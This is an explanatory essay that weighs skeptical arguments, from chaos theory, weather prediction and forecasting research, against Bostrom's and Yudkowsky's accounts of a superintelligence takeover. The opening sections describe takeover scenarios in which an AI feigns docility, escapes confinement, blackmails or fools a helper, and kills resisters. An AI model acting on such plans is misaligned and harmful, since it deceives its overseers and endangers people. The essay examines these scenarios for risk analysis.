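# Would a superintelligence foresee everything and master skills without practice? The skeptical arguments and the replies

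## What do the skeptics claim, and what are they answering?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and AI researchers have long argued about whether one could carry out a takeover, which means gaining lasting power over humanity against people's will. In accounts where it succeeds, the AI usually plans a long way ahead and is good at hacking, deception or weapons design from the start. Skeptics argue that the future is too unpredictable for elaborate plans, however clever the planner, and that real-world skills come only with practice, which takes time. If they are right, an AI that tried to seize power would probably make mistakes along the way, giving people a chance to notice and stop it.

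### The view under attack

The best-known statement of the view is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chapter 6 concerns what a digital superintelligence could do if it set out to control the world. Bostrom thinks an IQ score would be useless here because nobody knows what a machine with an IQ of several thousand could do. The chapter instead lists six strategically important tasks, and Bostrom calls outstanding ability at any of them a "superpower". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

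| Superpower | Skills it covers | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement, swaying governments |
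| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Escaping, stealing money and computing power, seizing infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom expects a mature superintelligence to have all six, but it need not begin with them. An AI that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. In his scenario, the takeover has four phases. First, researchers create a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence rises rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret by working out a robust long-term plan, pretending to be docile and, if its makers have confined it, escaping. Fourth, it acts openly once it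 no longer needs secrecy, perhaps by killing the humans who could resist.

These claims rest on a comparison with other animals. Bostrom argues that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have slightly expanded faculties, so a mind with a much larger advantage should be extremely powerful. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replied that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such power, so a supercomputer might be to a human only what an elephant is to a mouse. Davis's objection is broader than the next two, which give specific reasons why intelligence might not lead to power.

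### What a takeover story takes for granted

Bostrom illustrates the secret phase with a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, quotes an early version in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). In that version, the events take only a few days. A smarter-than-human AI absorbs all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later, it has learned to design artificial proteins that fold as it wishes. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such molecules, and the parcels arrive two days later. Once mixed, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced devices. In Bostrom's retelling, the AI needs someone to mix the proteins, so it pays, blackmails or fools a person into doing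 it.

To take the computers, the AI must be able to hack without practice. To design the protein, it must be able to do research without practice and foresee how molecules it has never handled will behave. Recruiting the helper takes only a little skill with people. Bostrom points out that people talk gullible strangers into following simple instructions every day. The mixing depends on both assumptions, because the device has to work without a series of failed prototypes. The plan requires less foresight about human affairs, since the AI has to predict only for a few days that no laboratory will query the order and no government will intervene.

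In a more extreme story, the AI relies on foresight alone. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson recount it in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that causes the person talking with it to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they see. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow and that ends with microscopic factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson think the plan is ridiculous because an unpredictable process somewhere in the sequence would break it. But they know the story only from conversation and found no written example, and they grant that few people's views depend on it. Refuting it does not refute the mail-order scenario, which has far fewer steps.

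Refuting the mail-order scenario would not refute Bostrom either, since he warns readers against fixing on the details of any one story. He thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than a human can. Yudkowsky defends the same idea in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that a person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The comparison is fair, but nobody can check how much foresight or practice a plan would need if nobody can describe it. The skeptics therefore argue against the general assumptions.

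### The foresight objection

The foresight objection is that intelligence cannot predict far enough ahead to make elaborate long-range plans work. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the opposite in 1814: an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could see the whole future as plainly as the past. If the world were that predictable, enough intelligence would bring mastery of anything.

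Heninger and Johnson (2023) answer Laplace with chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow exponentially, so prediction fails after a finite time. No instrument measures anything with perfect precision, so there is always some error to grow, and thinking harder does not remove it. Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence whose cognitive ability, memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics, so any limit on its abilities also applies to every lesser system.

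How much such ceilings matter depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. AI Impacts illustrates it with three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could not do noticeably better. Chess has plenty of headroom, and the best machines have been stronger than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, the ball's motion is chaotic, so nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. Planning in pinball has little headroom because it is too hard for any mind. A machine could still beat people at pinball, but only by reacting faster or by sending the ball through the less chaotic parts of the board.

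The weak form of the foresight objection holds that there are some things no mind can predict. The strong form holds that these limits deny a superintelligence any decisive advantage over people, as if the struggle for power were mostly unpredictable. Chaos theory directly supports the weak form. To establish the strong form, a skeptic must also show that a takeover depends on the things that can't be predicted, and that a superintelligence couldn't get around them by reacting quickly or choosing a safer route.

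In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala summarized earlier arguments by Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) that past a certain point extra intelligence brings only limited benefit, because the possibilities to consider multiply too fast. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. Few people have pressed the argument from chaos harder than Heninger and Johnson, but they don't go as far as these writers. They accept that many tasks still have ample room for improvement, and on AI Impacts they call it unlikely that humans using narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

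### The practice objection

The practice objection is that real-world skills cannot be learned without practising them in the world, which takes time. Kelly made an early case for a closely related point in a Technium essay, in direct answer to the mail-order story. Kelly rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them cleverly enough. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, he argues, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a fast mind cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly therefore expects "not much" to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He grants that such an AI would speed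 up science, perhaps significantly, but denies that it would produce an instant leap.

Kelly wrote about knowledge, and François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made a similar argument about intelligence in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which MIRI's reply quotes at length. Chollet says that people who fear a runaway AI picture a brain in a jar, which somebody can make smarter without changing anything around it. He argues that real intelligence develops together with a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus might not learn to use the eight-legged body or survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language later. He adds that if the brain were what counted, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power, but most do not.

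The weak form of the claim about practice is that any learner needs some experience of a task before it can do the task well. The strong form is that a superintelligence would need so much experience, and would gain it so slowly, that it would have no decisive advantage. On this view, it could not immediately master politics or war.

The writing on both objections is scattered over nearly two decades. Kelly wrote in 2008, and Chollet and Sotala in 2017. Barak and Edelman published in 2022, as did Sokolsky, who argued that reasoning is no substitute for data. AI Impacts published its work on chaos in 2023. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has made a related case in the newsletter Understanding AI, emphasizing tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed argues that AI systems will master most skills only through use across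 the economy.

### How present AI systems get their abilities

Most of these writers had to discuss AI in the abstract. We can now look at how the leading systems learn, and the process doesn't closely resemble that of either a brain in a jar or a human apprentice.

The core of such a system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over a large part of everything people have written. The network gets better at this by learning grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, which all help to predict the next word.

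Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic test or a judge scores the attempt, and the training program makes outputs like those that scored well more likely. Developers need a supply of these practice tasks, which they call environments. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, in which one engineer spends about a week on an environment meant to fix a single failure observed in a leading model.

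Developers then use the model as an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a task through many actions with little human help. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model decides what to do next. The adjustable numbers stay fixed in ordinary use, so what the agent finds out is kept only in notes or records it can reread, unless the developer trains a later version on them.

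So these systems do practise, on an enormous scale and with many copies working at once, but mostly on written or artificial tasks. Skeptics who make the strong practice objection now have to explain why that kind of practice is insufficient. Reed argues that for most jobs, the written record contains commentary on the work but no trace of the work being done, and that computer code is the main exception.

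### What the defenders accept

Serious people who argue that AI is dangerous do not claim that a superintelligence would know everything or need no experience. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that a general learner needs "some amount" of experience before it can handle a specific problem. This does not imply that the amount is large, or that collecting it takes three decades rather than three days.

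A rule that goes back to the eighteenth century shows the gap between the two claims. Suppose that a coin lands heads with some unknown frequency, and that every frequency from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses, the rule gives a probability of heads of one half. After four heads and no tails it gives five sixths, and after 150 heads and 75 tails about two thirds. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time. Somebody who knew this would predict well from the first toss. A learner who starts with no knowledge of the coin and uses the rule will probably be near three quarters within a dozen tosses, and close to 73 percent after a couple of hundred. The learner needs experience, but soon predicts almost as well as the person who knew.

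Yudkowsky uses the example against Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but the average includes worlds without any pattern, where a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. The actual world has patterns, and some learners are much better than others at finding them. Yudkowsky answers the point about the modest power of people with high IQs by noting that all human brains are variations on one design. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but nobody could have validly inferred from this that humans would never reach the Moon.

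The coin example shows that the necessary experience can be small, but not that it is small for hacking, persuasion or war, where a trial may be expensive, slow and hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's real-life case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed everything humans had learned about the board game Go after three days of self-play, which is reinforcement learning against copies of itself. But a computer can hold the complete rules of Go and generate as many games as needed, while nobody has the complete rules of a negotiation.

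The defenders make a similar concession about foresight. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but answers that humans may be far short of them. Yudkowsky calls the inference from limited to safe "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the counterexample of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but which no protective suit would let anyone survive. The dispute is therefore over how far ahead a plan for seizing power has to reach, how much better than people a machine could predict events that far ahead, and how many real-world trials it would need before it was good enough to win.

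## How far ahead can any mind predict a physical system?

The way chaos limits prediction is easiest to see in a system simple enough to calculate by hand. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, chose an idealized pinball machine. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks as long as possible. The ball's path follows from school geometry, so extra intelligence would not reveal any hidden rule. The only thing the player doesn't know exactly is where the ball starts.

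### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. The ball's path misses the centre of the next disk by a distance b. The ball strikes the disk's edge at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and bounces off at an angle of 2θ to its incoming path.

Now imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They hit the disk at angles that differ by dθ = db / (R cos θ), so after the bounce their paths diverge by an angle of 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this gives

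new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error.

With Heninger's numbers, 2L / R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce. Suppose the player knows the starting position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, bringing it to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the middle of a disk, another that started an atom's width away may miss it. A real machine is harder to predict, because the calculation leaves out errors in the ball's speed, the slope of the board and the bumpers that kick the ball.

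The same reasoning applies to any chaotic system. If an initial error ε grows exponentially at a rate λ, it reaches a size Δ after a time of about

horizon ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ / ε).

Mathematicians call λ the Lyapunov exponent. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple average of past cases, so Δ is roughly the size of the system's ordinary variation. A more accurate forecast requires a smaller Δ, which shortens the horizon. If we count time in bounces in the pinball example, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6.

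| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 10 |
| Width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 12 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | 16 |

A thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only about four more predictable bounces, however good the initial measurement was. Mathematically, the foresight objection rests on the logarithm in the formula. A superintelligence could design better cameras and machine the parts more precisely, and Heninger accepts that it might predict the ball's motion after eight bounces better than people can. But predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision of the one before.

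Billiards is even more sensitive, because the balls roll further between collisions. A short derivation hosted by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory shows that the error again grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how far a ball travels before it hits another. The physicist Michael Berry published a calculation of this kind in 1978. According to Anecdote (2007), which retells it from Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, computing the ninth impact correctly requires allowing for the gravitational pull of a person standing beside the table, and by the fifty-sixth, every elementary particle in the universe has to be included.

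A rough calculation shows that the claim about the bystander is plausible. A 68 kg person standing a metre away shifts a ball by about two billionths of a metre in one second. A ball that rolls a metre between collisions covers about 17 times its diameter, and the shift grows by roughly that factor with each collision. After about six collisions, the shift is as large as the ball.

The paths of individual gas molecules can be predicted only for an extremely short time. A molecule in air travels a few hundred times its radius between collisions and collides several billion times a second. Even if each collision multiplied the error in its predicted position by only 100, an initial error of a trillionth of a trillionth of the molecule's width would grow to the full width in twelve collisions, or about two billionths of a second. Engineers can still predict the gas's pressure very accurately,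 because pressure depends on the average behaviour of an enormous number of molecules.

### Removable and irremovable uncertainty

Heninger and Johnson list several sources of error that chaos can amplify. Forecasters can reduce some of these errors by using more precise instruments, more accurate theories and finer computer arithmetic, and by including outside influences that earlier forecasters ignored. A superintelligence would presumably do well at all of this. Other errors come from the random motion of atoms and from quantum physics, and no amount of thought can remove them.

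In the pinball example, Heninger puts the uncertainty that no intelligence could remove at about the width of an atom. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its velocity must be, and concludes that no intelligence could ever predict more than twelve bounces. But the principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball, the product of the two uncertainties has to be at least 7 × 10⁻³⁴ square metres per second. The position can therefore be definite to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times less than the width of an atom, while the uncertainty in velocity stays too small to matter before the next bounce. By the horizon formula, this extra precision adds about ten bounces. Quantum physics alone would therefore set the limit near 22 bounces, although heat and tiny irregularities in the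 metal would make it much lower for any real machine. The limit is still low, but where it falls depends on which obstacles we assume a superintelligence could overcome.

Quantum effects can also suppress chaos in an isolated system. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, considered Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. Errors in predicting its rotation grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 days. If Hyperion were completely isolated, quantum effects would blur the ever finer detail that chaos creates, and the tumbling would give way to a more regular motion after about 37 years. But sunlight strikes Hyperion, and Berry estimates that the impact of a single photon is enough to destroy the quantum effect, so the chaos continues.

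For this reason, Berry thinks it misleading to say that chaos amplifies quantum indeterminacy. Chaos magnifies uncertainty from any source, while quantum physics on its own would eventually suppress the chaotic motion. This doesn't help the forecaster, who still cannot keep track of all the sunlight. A quantum calculation wouldn't help the pinball player either. According to Heninger, it would give some probability of finding the ball almost anywhere on the board, and even a superintelligence probably could not work out where the ball will turn up.

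Much about a chaotic system remains predictable after its detailed motion no longer is. Heninger and Johnson point out that in fairly simple chaotic systems, one can forecast the statistics of the motion, such as how often the system will be in a given state. They think a superintelligence could be better at this than people, and might find patterns we have missed. In more complicated systems, even the statistics can drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

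### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The pinball calculation is so clean because Heninger made up the machine. The atmosphere is a better test of how well anyone knows the limit on predicting a real system, because meteorologists have studied that limit for sixty years and can check their forecasts every day.

The usual answer is that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. People generally credit this limit to an influential 1969 analysis by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. But *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the figure to Charney and colleagues, who in 1966 found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

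Lorenz gave a reason to think that the atmosphere is harder to predict than pinball. In pinball, a player who could keep shrinking the initial error could see as far ahead as they liked, though the precision required would rise rapidly. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storm systems that cover half a continent, and errors in the small motions grow much faster than errors in the large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in the largest storm systems takes seven days to ruin a forecast. An error in systems half that size takes three and a half days to spread to the largest ones, an error at half that size again takes a day and three quarters to spread one step up, and so on. A forecaster who measured smaller and smaller motions could see 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ... days ahead. This sum never exceeds 14, so even an almost perfect measurement would not extend the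 forecast past that limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this rapid growth of errors from small scales to large ones, as distinct from ordinary chaos.

The 14-day figure for the real atmosphere's fixed limit is less certain. Vonich and Hakim cite several later studies that put the limit somewhat further out. One, from 2019, found that starting with a tenth of today's error would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, two runs of a detailed model with almost identical starting conditions lost all resemblance after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Lorenz's 1969 model also left out processes that affect the limit, as critics pointed out and Lorenz later acknowledged. All these figures come from models, so they can be no more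 reliable than the models' treatment of small-scale motion.

### Matching a month of weather after the fact

Vonich and Hakim asked whether there was any starting condition from which a good model would reproduce the actual weather for more than two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. GraphCast takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, and users make longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back into it.

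The procedure starts from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere on a given day in 2020. GraphCast produces a forecast, and a program compares it with the weather that followed. The program then works backwards through the neural network to find how each number in the reconstruction affected the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer and longer ones.

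Vonich and Hakim tried 732 starting times. Adjustment over 14 days of weather reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. They also adjusted 61 cases over 32 days of weather. Those forecasts passed a common test of usefulness until day 27.5 and still had some detectable skill on day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the program needed data on the following 32 days of weather to find the right starting condition for a 32-day forecast. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to identify such conditions in real time. Their argument is about what is possible in principle. If small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, they reason, no starting condition should keep a model close to the real weather for a month. The adjustments were also no larger than the errors meteorologists typically make when estimating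 the state of the atmosphere, so the adjusted snapshots could have been more accurate than the originals.

But the adjustments might have compensated for faults in GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted snapshots into Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. If the adjustments had simply made the snapshots more accurate, Pangu-Weather should have improved by a similar amount. Its error fell by at most 21 percent, on day four, when GraphCast's had fallen by 62 percent, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two snapshots and ignores some of the variables. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

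*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, by the same researchers (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026), strengthened that suspicion. They kept the starting snapshots unchanged and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. Over ten days, this cut the error by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the snapshots and 80 percent for doing both. Adjusting just 1,536 numbers, a tiny fraction of those in the network, cut the error on day ten by 71 percent. Chaos probably makes this kind of matching easier, because a small early change has large later effects, and a program given the actual outcome can search for a change that leads to it.

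Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the snapshots only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Under that rule, the changed snapshots alone reduced the error by 31 percent in GraphCast and 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79 and 14 percent without it. So some of the correction seems to reflect the real atmosphere, but far less than the original 86 percent suggested. They also reduced the error by 87 percent by allowing a fresh correction to the model for every day of the forecast, but that freedom makes it more likely that the program was merely fitting the known answer. They now say they are unsure whether the 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought. The two-week limit has survived this challenge, but it is less firmly established than before.

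### AI models without the butterfly effect

AI has nevertheless improved real weather forecasts. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, AI models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures up to two weeks ahead, while using far less computing power, and leading forecasting centres have begun to use them in daily operations. Earlier researchers had thought it hopeless to forecast from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models use about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks learn general patterns of change instead, so they don't need such a close match.

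These AI models forecast accurately but do not show the butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues disturbed the starting conditions very slightly, physics-based models amplified the disturbance enormously within a day or two, as Lorenz's argument implies. The AI models amplified it at a slower, steady rate, however small it was. The researchers suspected that the cause was the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A network trained on such data may learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average without learning how they spread errors.

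Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given every variable at every time step behaved much more like the true system, including its explosive growth of errors, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. They then compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that take steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something like it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add errors, and this could account for some of the drop. In the simplified atmosphere, however, shorter steps made little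 difference to the growth of errors unless the network was also given the fast variables, so step length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

This helps forecasters, who can make better predictions by ignoring a great deal of detail. But it also makes AI models weak evidence about the ultimate limit of prediction. GraphCast could stay close to the real weather for a month partly because it lacks the mechanism that Lorenz thought would make this impossible. In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim had instead suggested that small-scale errors may have little influence on large-scale weather in the real atmosphere too. The experiments so far cannot settle which interpretation is right.

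A long, realistic simulation is not evidence of foresight. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for up to two simulated years. Several broke down, one within about eight days, but a model called Aurora kept producing plausible weather with realistic seasons. It did so even when the researchers replaced the starting conditions with random noise or a picture of a cat. When they gave it the atmosphere of 1 January with the date 1 June, it moved to summer conditions within days. Aurora has learned what weather is generally like, which is a real achievement, but it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day many months ahead.

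### Where the ceiling lies

If errors grow exponentially and measurements are imperfect, there is a limit to how far ahead any mind can predict. Calculating that limit also requires knowing how fast the errors grow, how small the initial error could ever be and how much accuracy the forecaster needs. For pinball, changing the assumption about the smallest possible error moves the limit from 12 bounces to 22. For the atmosphere, experts still disagree about how errors grow at small scales, even though they know the underlying physics and have decades of daily measurements.

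Some chaotic systems can also be predicted for much longer than others. A pinball moving at a metre per second makes its twelve bounces in less than a second. Someone who knew Hyperion's rotation to one part in a million could, by the same formula, predict its tumbling for nearly four years. So a skeptic who shows that a plan depends on a chaotic system still has to show that the plan requires predicting that system in more detail, further ahead, than is possible.

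The formula also restricts how much a superintelligence could gain from better measurement. If errors double every day, as they do in GraphCast once the growth becomes steady, a forecaster with one-thousandth of the initial error gains only about ten days. A superintelligence might reach the limit of predictability where people fall well short of it, but measuring somewhat better would not take it far beyond present forecasts. Nobody has equations from which to calculate λ for a government or a negotiation, so the only way to find out how far ahead anyone can predict them is to compare past forecasts with what happened.

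## How well can human affairs be predicted, and does AI do it better?

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but political commentators rarely do, partly because they say that something "could" happen, which no event can disprove. Forecasting researchers therefore ask for a probability on a precise question with a deadline, such as whether a certain president will leave office by the end of the year, and score the answers afterwards.

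### The best possible score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who is certain and right scores 0, somebody who is certain and wrong scores 1, and somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

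Now suppose that an event has a true chance q of happening. Over many such events, the average score will be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² comes from the forecaster's error and is zero when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecaster. If the true chance q is 70 percent, this second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster, however intelligent, can get an average score below that.

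| Forecast for an event with a 70 percent chance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 |
| 60 percent | 0.22 |
| 70 percent | 0.21 |
| 80 percent | 0.22 |
| 90 percent | 0.25 |
| 100 percent | 0.30 |

The perfect forecaster is only 0.04 better here than someone who knows nothing and answers 50 percent. But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose three quarters of the events really have a 90 percent chance and the rest have a 10 percent chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart does best to answer 70 percent every time and scores 0.21, while one who can tell them apart scores 0.09. Nobody can look up the true chance of a coup or an election result, so a poor score may mean that the event was unpredictable or that the forecaster missed something.

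### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did hardly better on average than assigning every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their accuracy also fell as they forecast further ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock says it had declined toward chance by about five years out.

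These experts may have lacked useful practice. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers did not. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and quickly learn whether they were right, but political analysts seldom get such feedback. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock add that the relevant facts are hard to put into numbers, and that it is often unclear which past cases are similar enough to count.

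Starting in 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments on world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues compared them with ordinary participants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

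That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary forecasters were already close to the limit. In a chaotic system like pinball, predicting five times further ahead takes enormously better measurements. The superforecasters had much the same public information as everybody else but used it better. But 300 days is still less than a year, and their advantage doesn't show how much further ahead anyone could predict.

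Some things stay predictable for much longer because they change slowly, so politics, like physical systems, has no single prediction horizon. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

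### Predicting the course of a life

Perhaps human forecasters do badly because they have too little data or can't process enough of it. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this on individual lives (Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families with a child born around 2000. The organizers gave researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, from the child's birth to age nine. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The researchers could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

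Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used machine learning. The organizers scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entry scored about 0.2 for hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model using four pieces of information chosen by a sociologist did almost as well. The teams' predictions also resembled one another more than they resembled the actual outcomes, so the choice of method mattered little.

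This is good evidence that clever analysis can't extract much from that dataset, but weaker evidence about how predictable lives are in general. Four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and six years passed between the last survey the teams could use and the outcomes. Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the predictions had failed. In 2024, they argued that researchers should expect poor predictions of many life outcomes even with large datasets and complex algorithms, partly because surveys leave out things that matter. An AI that could read a family's messages every day would have much better information than the teams had, but it still could not know about an accident that hadn't happened yet.

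### Discoveries, reactions and rivals

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable for a logical reason. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he says that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. But nobody can predict by scientific methods what they themselves will discover, since anyone who could work out next year's discovery today would already have made it. Popper concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, and he extends the argument to calculating machines and whole societies of predictors.

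Popper's argument limits a superintelligence less than it limits people. A teacher who knows the answer to a problem can often predict what a student will find, and a superintelligence might likewise foresee many human discoveries, but it could not foresee its own in detail. If its own discoveries changed the world as much as Bostrom expects, it could not foresee the resulting history either. Popper's conclusion also applies only to the overall course of history, so it sets no limit on predicting next month's election.

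People also react to predictions. Suppose an epidemic has an 80 percent chance of reaching a city if nobody expects it, and every 10 points of announced probability leads people to take precautions that cut the real chance by 5 points. If a forecaster announces 80 percent, the real chance falls to 40 percent and the forecast is wrong. An announcement of about 53 percent would be accurate, because the real chance would then also be about 53 percent. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the announcement. A forecaster still has to know how people will react in order to find it.

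Keeping a forecast secret prevents people from reacting to it, but a rival who wants the forecast to fail can still defeat it by acting at random. For example, a general who can attack along either of two roads can toss a coin to choose between them. The defenders will then guess right only half the time, however intelligent they are.

In markets, forecasters compete away each other's advantage. One developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether the developer could do it again, the developer said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten, July 2026).

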